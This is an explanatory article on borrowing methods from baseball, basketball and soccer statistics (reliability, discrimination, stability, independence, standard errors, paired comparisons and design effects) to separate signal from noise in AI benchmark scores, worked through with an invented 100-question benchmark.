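# Separating signal from noise in AI benchmarks with methods from sports statistics

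## Benchmark scores and player statistics as measurements

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or errands on a website. The result is usually a single percentage. Developers advertise it, buyers use it to choose models, and commentators treat a rise of a few points as progress. Like other measurements, a benchmark score reflects luck and flaws in the benchmark as well as the model's ability. Baseball statistics have the same problem. A batter who hits well for a month may be good or lucky, and analysts have developed methods to estimate how much skill and luck each contributed to his record. Most of these methods can be applied to AI models, though some need changes first.

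### How a benchmark produces a percentage

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. In the simplest case, a human or automatic grader marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model's score is the share of 1s. When many models take the same test, the marks form a table with one row per model and one column per item. Truong and Koyejo (2025) call this table the response matrix in the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science* and list the sizes of some real ones. The table for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, has 48 models by 12,257 questions. The table for SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, has 134 systems by 500 tasks, and the one for WebArena, a test of completing tasks on websites, has only 14 systems by 812 tasks.

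A row can represent a model together with its harness, which is the software, prompts and tools that the tester wraps around the model to run the test. For long tasks with many steps, Truong and Koyejo treat the two together as the thing being tested, because the harness's way of searching and recovering from errors contributes a good deal to the result. Two laboratories with different harnesses can therefore get different rows for the same model on the same items.

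### The little baseball that matters

Sabermetrics is the statistical study of baseball. Bill James coined the word, partly in honour of the Society for American Baseball Research, and in 1980 defined it as "the search for objective knowledge about baseball". The Society repeats this definition in its introduction to Birnbaum's *A Guide to Sabermetric Research*.

A plate appearance (PA) is one completed turn of a batter against a pitcher. Strikeout rate is the share of plate appearances that end in a strikeout, when the batter gets three strikes without putting the ball into the field. Other plate appearances end with a ball in play, which the batter hits to where the fielders have a chance to catch or stop it. Whether a ball in play becomes a hit depends on the batter, but also on where the fielders happen to stand. Batting average is hits divided by at-bats, which are plate appearances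 minus walks (free passes to first base) and a few other outcomes. An average of .300, or three hits in ten at-bats, is good. A regular player gets 600 to 700 plate appearances in a season.

A plate appearance in baseball corresponds to an item in a benchmark, and the data can be laid out the same way. *A New Way to Look at Sample Size*, Pemstein and Dolinar's analysis for the baseball site FanGraphs, uses a table with a row for each player and a column for each plate appearance, much like a response matrix with a row for each model and a column for each item. But every model faces the same item 37, whereas each batter has his 37th plate appearance against a different pitcher on a different day. Because the models share items, testers can estimate how hard each item is, and item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability and difficulty together, depends on that.

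### Where the formulas came from

Psychologists invented the arithmetic for such tables to analyze mental tests and school examinations, and it is now called classical test theory. Charles Spearman laid its foundations in 1904. In 1910, Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for how a test's consistency grows with its length. Lee Cronbach added the most widely used measure of consistency in 1951, and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out the whole theory as axioms in 1968.

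Baseball analysts adopted the idea of reliability from testing much later, and they acknowledged the source. In *525,600 Minutes*, Pizza Cutter (2007) asked how many plate appearances a player needs before a statistic means anything. He had previously picked minimums that sounded about right. Pizza Cutter was the pen name of Russell Carleton, who later recalled in Baseball Prospectus that he had been a graduate student at the time, with the words "measurement reliability" fresh in his mind. Pemstein and Dolinar state that the idea of reliability comes from classical test theory, and they translate its "true score" into the baseball phrase "true talent". The Hardball Times' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* lists the analysts' methods under their original names from testing, including Cronbach's alpha and the Kuder-Richardson formulas.

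Baseball can offer AI benchmarking practical experience but little new theory. Baseball analysts have put dozens of statistics through the same checks, in public and on shared records, and each season they can test them again on new data from many of the same players.

### True scores and two kinds of error

The Hardball Times' *What's past is prologue* writes out the model for baseball: observed performance equals true talent plus random error plus bias. In words that fit players and AI models alike:

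observed score = true score + random error + systematic error

The observed score is what the player or model got. Random error is the part due to chance. A model that picks its words partly at random may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next, and a well-hit ball may go straight to a fielder. These errors raise some scores and lower others, so they tend to cancel as the number of items or plate appearances grows. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction each time. If the answer key is wrong on four questions, a model that knows the right answers loses four points on every run. If the questions and answers were in a model's training data, a fault known as contamination, the model gains points on every run. Lengthening the test does not reduce systematic error if the added questions have the same fault.

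In *What's past is prologue*, "true" means only "repeatable under the same conditions". Formally, the true score is the average that a model or player would reach over endless repetitions of the test. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025), a chapter in a standard handbook of testing, contrasts this with a "platonic" reading, in which the true score is the real amount of whatever the test is supposed to measure. Critics found the platonic reading of little scientific use because qualities such as intelligence or skill are hard to define explicitly.

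If a true score is an average over repetitions, someone has to decide what counts as a repetition, and Lee and Harris say no single answer is right for every purpose. A tester can run the same 100 questions again or write 100 new ones of the same kind. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, calls the first result benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on the questions actually in the test, and the second generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider population of similar questions. People who quote a benchmark score usually have generalized accuracy in mind. In NIST's example of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy because the choice of questions then counts as luck too. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

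Unlike the three-part equation, classical test theory has only two parts, true score and random error, with no separate term for systematic error. Suppose a model would get 60% on clean questions but gains 5 points on a particular benchmark because some of the answers leaked into its training data. Over a thousand runs of that benchmark, its average would settle at 65%, which classical test theory would define as its true score. Truong and Koyejo write that systematic errors inflate the true score and leave the error term unchanged. The three-part equation splits the 65 into 60 and 5, which is more useful for measuring ability, but finding that split requires evidence beyond reruns of the same test, such as results on new questions.

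### Variance, correlation and reliability

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the average, then averaging the squares. Two models that score 55% and 65% are each 5 points from their average of 60%, so the variance is 25. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 5 points, and is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the scores.

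Analysts prefer to calculate with variance because variances add. As long as luck has nothing to do with ability:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of random error

The scores on a leaderboard will therefore usually be more spread out than the models' true abilities, because some of the gap between top and bottom is luck.

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

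reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

Reliability runs from 0, where all the differences in scores are luck, to 1, where none are. Nobody can observe true scores, but correlation provides an indirect way to calculate this fraction. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together. At 1 they move in perfect step, and at 0 there is no such tendency. If the same group takes two equivalent tests, the true scores are the same both times, but the luck on one test is unrelated to the luck on the other. Only the true scores can make the two sets of results agree, so the correlation between them equals the reliability of either test.

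Carleton, writing as Pizza Cutter, made his two equivalent tests by splitting each batter's plate appearances into odd- and even-numbered ones. With 300 in each group, the correlation between groups was .844 for strikeout rate but only .328 for batting average. Over half a season, then, the differences between batters are mostly real in strikeout rate but mostly noise in batting average. A statistic's stabilization point is the sample size at which its reliability reaches a chosen level, often .50 or .70.

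Reliability depends on how much the test takers differ in ability. Pemstein and Dolinar simulated two groups of batters, both centred on .300 with 100 plate appearances per batter, and varied only the spread of talent. The luck in a single plate appearance stayed about the same, but reliability was much higher in the more varied group. Similarly, a benchmark that ranks a varied group of models well may be nearly useless for ranking the five best.

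Reliability also depends on what stays the same between the two tests. Odd and even plate appearances come from the same days, with the batter in the same health and using the same swing. Using a closely related method, Carleton estimated in a Baseball Prospectus article that the reliability of strikeout rate was about .70 after 60 plate appearances. When he compared consecutive blocks of 60 for the 264 batters who had reached 300 plate appearances in 2011, the correlation fell to about .50. The blocks were as long as before, but a batter may have tired, picked up a bad habit or changed his swing between one block and the next. A strikeout rate that is repeatable under the same conditions may therefore not be repeated the next month.

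### Validity

A measure can be perfectly reliable without being valid, which means measuring what its users think it measures. In Carleton's example, 25 people are asked what colour the sky is, and all of them give the same wrong answer, that it is green with orange polka dots.

For benchmarks, the gap is between the score and the claim people base on it. *Validity*, a chapter in the newer edition of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. The score describes only those 500 questions, so anyone who concludes that the model reasons well is also making a claim about other questions, other formats and real use. The chapter also describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose makers copied the items from a popular programming tutorial site. Its rankings are very stable and it passes every consistency check, but the top models are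 exactly those that had the site in their training data, so the benchmark measures memory for particular solutions.

Contamination can make a benchmark look more reliable. If only some models have seen the answers, their advantage recurs on every run and widens the repeatable differences between models. Lee and Harris make the more general point that bias that varies between test-takers counts as true-score variance, so it raises reliability but may lower validity. High reliability therefore does not rule out contamination.

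A measurement must be reliable to be valid. *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook, gives an example in which a colleague retests ten models the next day and gets a different order near the top, though the models have not changed. A ranking that changes that much with every run cannot be a valid measure of any property of the models.

AI researchers have only recently started to take validity seriously. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues compare much current practice to judging who is smarter by a sudoku race. They reviewed more than 400 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that about half of the papers didn't clearly define what they meant to measure. Without a definition, it is hard to say what counts as evidence of validity. Evidence of predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that people care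 about, depends less on agreed definitions.

### An invented benchmark

We can try the methods on a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, each marked right or wrong. Twenty models each take it once. Their mean score is 60%, the standard deviation of their observed scores is 8 percentage points, and the best model scores 75%.

On a leaderboard, the winner's 75% would look clearly better than the 20 models' average of 60%. But some of the 8-point spread in scores must be luck. If most of it is, the order of the models means little, and someone has to work out how many more questions would make the ranking reliable. The winner's 75% is also probably too high, because the highest of 20 scores tends to belong to a model that was lucky as well as good. An analyst would move it some way back toward the average, a step called shrinkage, and would want to know whether the same model comes first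 on 100 new questions.

More data of the same kind will not solve every problem with a benchmark. Some of the 100 questions may have wrong answers in the key or may have leaked to some of the models. Two models may have equal scores because one did better on the easy questions and the other on the hard ones. The benchmark may add little because it ranks models the same way an older one does. A company choosing a model for a particular job also cannot tell from the table of right and wrong answers alone whether the model that scored 75% will do that job better than one that scored 65%.

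## Discrimination, stability and independence of a statistic

Baseball has at least three versions of Wins Above Replacement, a statistic that estimates how many more games a team won with a given player than it would have won with a readily available substitute. Basketball and hockey have dozens of statistics, and a manager or gambler has to decide which ones to trust. *Meta-Analytics* (Franks, D'Amour and colleagues, 2016) proposes three measures for comparing them, called meta-metrics (statistics about statistics), each ranging from 0 to 1. Discrimination measures how well a statistic separates players within a season. Stability measures how far a player's value persists from season to season once chance is removed. Independence measures how much information a statistic adds to the others.

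Franks and colleagues borrowed from psychometrics, as baseball analysts had before them. At the time, most such work on sports was published on blogs. Analysts have since calculated discrimination and stability for statistics in other sports, including soccer (ElHabr, *Meta-Analytics for Soccer*, 2023) and Australian football (Carey, Matteo and colleagues, *Meta Metrics in Australian Football*, 2026).

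### The parts of a season's figure

Franks and colleagues start from a model that splits a player's figure for one season into five parts. For a single statistic, it is:

X_sp = μ + Z_s + Z_p + Z_sp + ε_sp

- X_sp is the observed value for player p in season s.
- μ is the average over all players and seasons.
- Z_s is the season effect, a shift that all players share in season s.
- Z_p is the player effect, the lasting difference between player p and the average.
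- Z_sp is the player-by-season effect, which belongs to that player in that season only. An injury, a new swing or different teammates could cause it.
- ε_sp is chance.

Suppose a batter hits .290 in a league where the long-run average is .250. Perhaps hitters everywhere did a little better that year (+.005), he is a good hitter (+.030), a sore wrist held him back (−.010) and he was lucky (+.015). We can't separate these effects using one batting average, but we can estimate their typical sizes from many players over many seasons.

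Statisticians call this a mixed-effects model because it mixes a fixed number, μ, with effects treated as random draws. Each random effect has an average of zero and its own variance: σ²_S for seasons, σ²_P for players, σ²_SP for player-by-season effects and τ² for chance. In a single season, a sore wrist is hard to tell from a run of bad luck. Franks and colleagues separate the two by imagining an infinitely long season, in which chance would average out and the effect of the wrist would remain.

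### Discrimination and stability as ratios

Players in the same season share the same season effect, so it cannot separate them. The variance between players within a season is therefore σ²_P + σ²_SP + τ², and only τ² is chance. Discrimination is the share that is left:

discrimination = 1 − τ² / (σ²_P + σ²_SP + τ²) = (σ²_P + σ²_SP) / (σ²_P + σ²_SP + τ²)

This is the same as the reliability formula, with all variation not due to chance counted as true-score variation. So a player who is better this season only because his new teammates suit him still counts as truly different.

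Stability leaves chance out altogether. Without it, the total variance over all players and seasons is σ²_P + σ²_S + σ²_SP. A single player's values vary over the years by σ²_S + σ²_SP, since his lasting effect stays the same. Subtracting the second as a share of the first gives:

stability = 1 − (σ²_S + σ²_SP) / (σ²_P + σ²_S + σ²_SP) = σ²_P / (σ²_P + σ²_S + σ²_SP)

A stability of 1 means that every player keeps the same underlying value each season, and 0 means that one player's values vary as much over the years as the whole league's do. The paper's explanation of this formula is reversed because it describes the term subtracted from 1. A longer season would raise discrimination, because more games reduce the effect of chance, but it would not affect stability.

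Many statistics do not fit the additive model well. A percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, for example, and a count cannot be negative. Franks and colleagues therefore define both measures more generally and estimate chance by resampling, known as the bootstrap. A computer creates a new season of the same length by drawing at random from the games a team played, so that some games appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every player's statistics, and repeats the process many times. The variance of a player's statistic across these resampled seasons estimates the variance due to chance.

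ElHabr calculates discrimination and stability for statistics on soccer players in Europe's five biggest leagues. For assists (passes that lead to goals) in 2017/18, the average chance variance was 1.64 and the variance between players was 4.33, so discrimination was 1 − 1.64/4.33, or .62. Across all seasons, the variance within a player's career was 2.71, the total variance was 4.16 and the chance variance was 1.66. Subtracting the chance variance from both of the others gives a stability of 1 − (2.71 − 1.66)/(4.16 − 1.66), or .58. Discrimination averaged .95 for the share of passes completed, but only .18 for goals divided by expected goals, a popular measure of finishing skill. By that estimate, chance accounts for more than four-fifths of the variance between players in finishing.

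### Independence

To find out whether steals (taking the ball from an opponent) add anything to the other basketball statistics, an analyst can try to predict each player's steals from those statistics. R-squared is the share of the variance that the predictions account for, and independence is what they miss:

independence = 1 − R²

If steals had a correlation of .9 with a single other statistic, R² would be .81 and independence would be .19. For many statistics with differently shaped distributions, Franks and colleagues convert each one to a bell-curve scale that preserves the players' order, then estimate all the correlations on that scale.

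A statistic's independence depends on which other statistics it is compared with. In hockey, the share of a player's shifts that start in the defensive zone has an independence of almost 0, because the share that start in the offensive zone predicts it almost perfectly. If the offensive-zone share is left out of the comparison, the independence of the defensive-zone share rises sharply.

High independence means little for a statistic with poor discrimination. Franks and colleagues calculate independence from observed values, which include chance variation that other statistics can't predict, so a column of random numbers would score close to 1.

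Baseball analysts had already found the opposite problem, in which statistics are mostly signal but repeat one another. In *Evaluating Baseball Metrics Using a Point-Mass Mixture Random Effects Model*, McShane, Braunstein and colleagues examined 50 hitting statistics for 1,575 players from 1974 to 2008. For each statistic, they estimated the share of players who truly differ from the league average, and whose own records therefore predict their future better than the average does. The share was 99% for home runs per plate appearance, 98% for strikeout rate and 91% for batting average, but only 17% for the number of bunt hits. Many statistics scored high on this measure, but they were highly correlated with one another. McShane and colleagues concluded that the statistician Seymour Siwoff was right when he complained in 1980 that most new numbers "don't add much to what we already know".

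### Results from basketball and hockey

Franks and colleagues applied their measures to 70 statistics from the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 40 from the National Hockey League (NHL), using seasons from 2000 onward.

Three-point percentage, the share of long-range shots that a player makes, ranked last among the basketball statistics in both discrimination and stability. More than half of the variance between players within a season was due to chance. Franks and colleagues think this is probably because shooters' true percentages are close together, so chance can easily outweigh the differences. A player's percentage also depends on how well his team gets him open shots, which can change from year to year. Franks and colleagues got a more discriminating and more stable statistic by pulling each season's percentage toward the player's career average, a form of shrinkage.

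Free-throw percentage doesn't separate players well within a season, but it is very stable across seasons. A free throw is an unguarded shot after a foul, so teammates and tactics hardly matter, and the skill fades little with age. A manager may need several seasons of free throws to tell two players apart, but can then expect the difference to last.

Totals, which grow with playing time, separated players better than rates per minute or per game did, but they were less stable, partly because injured players miss games. Franks and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, since a total measures what a player contributed over a season and a rate is closer to his skill.

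The other 69 basketball statistics together explained about 60% of the variance in steals, which gives steals an independence of about .40, among the highest in the set. In hockey, the other statistics explained only 27% of the variance in takeaways, the equivalent of steals. Both sports have few defensive statistics, so each one overlaps less with the rest. Five popular measures of overall basketball skill were much more alike, and a single combined score explained about three-quarters of the variation in all five.

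Rebounds and blocked shots scored well on both discrimination and stability, but mainly because they reflect a player's position. Tall centres collect many of both and small guards few. Differences between centres and guards don't help a team that needs a centre. Among centres alone, both statistics separate players less well and are less stable. Franks and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the measures for the group that the decision concerns.

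The same thing happens with AI models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) splits the variance of individual grades into its sources, using benchmarks on which one language model grades the answers of others. On Arena-Hard, one of four sets of questions, differences between the tested systems made up 19.2% of the variance when the group ranged from 2024 models to the newest. With only ten current frontier models, the share was between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets. These shares are for single grades, and averaging over many questions would raise them.

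### Translating the array to AI

Franks and colleagues treat their data as a three-dimensional array of players, seasons and statistics. Benchmark results can form a similar array.

| Sports data | AI benchmark data |
|---|---|
| Player | Model |
| Season | Edition of a benchmark |
| Game | Item |
| Statistic | Benchmark |

An item here corresponds to a game, because Franks and colleagues resample games, although it is closer in size to a plate appearance. An edition is a new set of items built to the same plan. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition that AI developers use as a benchmark, has new problems every year, so each year's exam is an edition. The harness corresponds roughly to the team, since it can help or hinder a model without being part of the model.

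On the invented benchmark of 100 questions, the standard deviation of the 20 models' scores was 8 points, so the variance was 64. For a model with a true score of 60%, drawing 100 questions at random produces a chance variance of 60 × 40 / 100, or 24. Discrimination is about 1 − 24/64, or .63.

Estimating stability requires at least two editions, because a single one cannot show which differences last. Suppose the makers publish a new edition each year. Of the 40 points of variance that are not chance, 30 come from lasting differences between models and 10 from how well each edition happens to suit each model. Suppose also that some editions are harder than others for every model, which adds a season variance of 20. Stability is then 30 / (30 + 20 + 10), or .50. Keeping the difficulty constant would raise stability to 30/40, or .75, but it would not change the order of the models, so someone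 who cares only about rankings can leave the season variance out.

### Signal for one decision, noise for another

Whether a source of variation counts as signal depends on what someone is trying to decide. Franks and colleagues contrast two decisions about players. Attribution means giving credit for what has already happened, as when voters choose the most valuable player of the season. Acquisition means deciding whether to sign or keep a player. If a lucky shot won a game, whether the player could do it again matters little for attribution, but it is what matters most for acquisition. Variation due to luck and good teammates is therefore noise in acquisition decisions, even though it counts as signal in attribution.

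Deciding who won a leaderboard is like deciding who gets the award. On the invented benchmark, the model with 75% won, however lucky it was, and all 64 points of variance count. A company choosing a model to deploy is like a team signing a player. It will not get the same questions again and will probably use a different harness, so only the 30 points from lasting differences, or 47% of the variance, are useful to it. Under these assumptions, the expected correlation between the models' scores on one edition and the next is also .47.

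Researchers who study AI training separate signal from noise in yet another way. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. About 9% of the variance in scores was associated with who contributed the model, compared with about 4% for its architecture, or basic design. The contributor is a proxy for things the leaderboard does not record, such as training data and tuning methods. The paper describes this variance as "noise only relative to the question" of what architecture explains. Someone comparing architectures would want to remove it, but someone looking for good training methods would want to study it.

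Developers also use benchmarks to choose training data. They train small models on each candidate dataset and hope that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested when this works. They defined signal as the spread of scores between models, and noise as the fluctuation in one model's score over its last few checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether a benchmark would lead developers to the right choice, with a correlation of .79, but neither measure predicted this well alone. These developers treat the difference between one checkpoint and the next as noise, but a customer receives a single checkpoint, so any real difference between it and its neighbours affects the model the customer uses.

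Even a lasting difference between AI models may not be enough to decide what to do. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) treat the step from a model's performance to a decision as a separate inference with its own conditions. The decision rule must reflect what is useful for the purpose, treat subgroups fairly and not harm the wider system. The variances in the statistical model give no information about whether these conditions are met.

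### Where models differ from players

Players age, get hurt and learn, but a released model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training) stays the same. If its score changes from one edition of a benchmark to the next by more than chance can explain, the cause must be the test or its conditions. For example, the new questions may suit the model less well, the harness may have changed, or the old answers may have leaked into its training data. Low stability in a benchmark therefore points to the measurement, whereas in a basketball statistic it may reflect real changes in the players. Analysts should treat a new version released under an old name as a separate model.

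The models also answer the same questions, so an easy edition raises all the scores without necessarily changing the gaps between models. The 24 points of chance variance on the invented benchmark include this shared luck. They therefore overstate how much luck contributes to the differences between models, which makes .63 a conservative estimate of discrimination. The problem is smaller in sports because players on different teams have different schedules.

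Unlike players, the models on a leaderboard may be closely related. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies or blends of a few base models, and Hardy and colleagues warn that treating them as independent makes results look more precise than they are. Models from different companies can also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined four-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, matched on more than 99% of their shared errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors. A leaderboard of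 twenty models may therefore contain much less information about how models vary than twenty independent models would.

Finally, the block of data is mostly empty. A basketball player gets a figure for nearly every statistic just by playing, but someone has to pay to run a model on each benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks and found results for only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. After they merged duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with 23.3% of the pairs filled. The gaps are not random, because scores for popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented. An estimate of a benchmark's independence therefore rests mainly on well-known models and may not hold for the rest.

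### Relevance

Discrimination, stability and independence describe only the internal quality of a statistic. Hockey analysts debate whether to count shot attempts with Corsi, which includes blocked shots, or Fenwick, which excludes them. Corsi did better on both discrimination and stability, but Franks and colleagues point out that Fenwick might still better predict how a team performs. They suggest adding a fourth criterion, relevance, which could describe what a statistic means or measure how well it predicts wins or revenue. As an extreme example, they give the zip code of an athlete's birthplace, which would separate players perfectly, never change and be independent of every other statistic, but would not help anyone judge a player's value to a team.

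## Sources of error in a benchmark score

A model's score can change while its ability stays the same. The tester may draw different questions, the model may answer the same question differently on a second run, or a computer may run out of memory during a task. A longer test reduces the error from the choice of questions, and rerunning the same test reduces the error from variation between runs, but neither corrects mistakes in the answer key.

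| Source of error | Do more questions reduce it? | Do reruns of the same questions reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions the test includes | Yes | No |
| Randomness in the model's output | Yes | Yes |
| Which training checkpoint the developer tests | Partly | No |
| Prompt wording, harness, computing resources | No | Only if they vary between runs |
| Mistakes by the grader | Only random mistakes | Only random mistakes |
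| Wrong answer keys and faulty tasks | Not if the new questions have the same faults | No |
| Leaked answers | Not if the new answers have leaked too | No |

### The standard error of a percentage

Suppose a model has a probability p of getting a randomly drawn question right. Its mark is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average mark is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by how often they occur gives the variance of one mark:

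p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the questions are independent, their variances add, and the number of right answers out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed score and the true score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 60% on the invented 100-question benchmark has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. Squaring 4.9 gives the chance variance of 24 used earlier to calculate discrimination. Halving the error would take 400 questions.

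Testers usually use the standard error to calculate a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 50.4% to 69.6%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged researchers who test language models to adopt this practice, which was standard in other fields but rare in theirs.

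The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The curve fits poorly when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores and counted how often the intervals contained those scores. The nominal 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The method fails when a model answers every question correctly, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the interval has no width.

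Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and stays between 0% and 100%. The choice of formula matters for strong models on short tests. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 research problems in theoretical physics. The usual formula gives an interval of 94% to 102%, while Wilson's gives roughly 90% to 99.6%.

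### What reruns can and cannot remove

The 4.9 points combine two kinds of random error, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions were drawn, and prediction noise comes from randomness in the model's answers. Their variances add up to the total variance.

Suppose a model always solves 40% of the questions in the wider population, never solves 20%, and solves the remaining 40% half the time, which gives it a true score of 60%. A question in the last group has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from one run to the next, and the others have none, so the average prediction variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so differences between questions account for the other 0.14. Averaging over k runs divides the 0.10 by k but does not change the 0.14.

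| Runs of the same 100 questions | Error for these questions only | Error for all questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 0.3 points | 3.8 points |

After a hundred runs, the tester knows almost exactly how the model does on these 100 questions. But if the questions happen to be easier than average, the average of the runs will still overstate the model's score on the wider population. Only adding new questions can bring the error in estimating that score below 3.7 points.

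The right column depends on what the tester wants to know. Sometimes only the fixed questions matter, as in Wang's examples of a driving theory test with published questions and a famous open problem. The usual formula then overstates the error (4.9 points instead of 3.2 for one run), as NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* points out. The opposite mistake, which Wang found in published benchmarks, is to run a benchmark a few times, report the spread of the results as the error, and then draw conclusions about general ability.

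Rerunning a test can reduce the error in its score by different amounts, even for tests with the same average. NIST compared two sets of tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set had word problems about small tables of data, and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic set, the models performed more consistently across runs of the same table question, but their performance varied more between questions. Reruns would therefore reduce error more on the logic set, while adding new questions would reduce it more on the table set.

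The randomness is considerable on long tasks, where one early choice can change everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, from three models in two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should remove the randomness from how a model chooses its words. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points from single runs.

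### Comparing two models question by question

Most people read benchmarks to compare models, and here the shared questions are an advantage. Suppose that model A scores 68% on the invented benchmark and model B scores 60%, with these marks:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 58 | 10 | 68 |
| A wrong | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Someone who sees only the totals has to treat them as independent measurements, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. The standard error is √((0.68 × 0.32 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 100), or 6.8 points. The 95% interval for A's lead is 8 ± 13.3 points, so B might well be the better model.

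A paired comparison subtracts B's mark from A's on each question, then averages the differences. The difference is +1 on the 10 questions that only A solved, −1 on the 2 that only B solved, and 0 on the other 88. The average difference is still 0.08, but its variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136, which gives a standard error of √(0.1136 / 100), or 3.4 points. The interval shrinks to 8 ± 6.6 points, so chance no longer easily explains A's lead.

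The error falls because the two models find mostly the same questions hard. An unlucky draw of difficult questions lowers both scores, and the subtraction cancels it out. In symbols:

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B)

Covariance measures how much the two sets of marks rise and fall together. Comparing totals leaves it out, as does the common practice of checking whether two error bars overlap. For example, 68 ± 9.1 and 60 ± 9.6 overlap a great deal, even though the paired test detects a difference between the models.

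These two invented models agree more than most real ones. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of real models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score when each model answers each question once. On our benchmark that would be 4.9 points, and an 8-point lead would fall short of the 9.6 needed.

Pairing works best together with reruns, because pairing reduces the error from the choice of questions and reruns reduce the randomness in the answers. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. The smallest difference that a comparison of single-run totals can detect is 11 points. Either pairing or averaging many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

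Paired errors are hard to show on a leaderboard, because each one applies to a pair of models and a leaderboard has room for only one error bar per model. Twenty models make 190 pairs. Wang suggests that benchmark makers release every model's score on every question, so that anyone can calculate the error for the pair they care about.

### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. GSM-Symbolic, for instance, produces many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. A model that can solve one version can usually solve the others, so each extra version adds little information.

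Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per source, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between sources. ρ is 0 when questions from one source are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they are interchangeable. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so the 100 questions give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. If our invented benchmark had this structure, its standard error would be 13.6 points instead of 4.9.

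Qiu tested how sharing templates between problems affects the error in a score by drawing many sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from ten templates. The ordinary confidence intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the right score only 51% of the time.

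Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of grouping from the test results themselves. This works when there are many groups, but ten templates provide little information about how templates differ. Qiu tried a similar method that resamples whole templates, and it succeeded 85% of the time with ten templates. Taking ρ from earlier results on other questions raised the success rate for the grouped tests to between 93% and 98%.

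The effect is smaller when tasks within a group are less alike. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and differences between projects account for only about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

### Training checkpoints, and another meaning of "noise"

A model's score also fluctuates during training. Heineman and colleagues tested a small model at its last 30 checkpoints, any of which could have been the developer's stopping point. The model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points across them.

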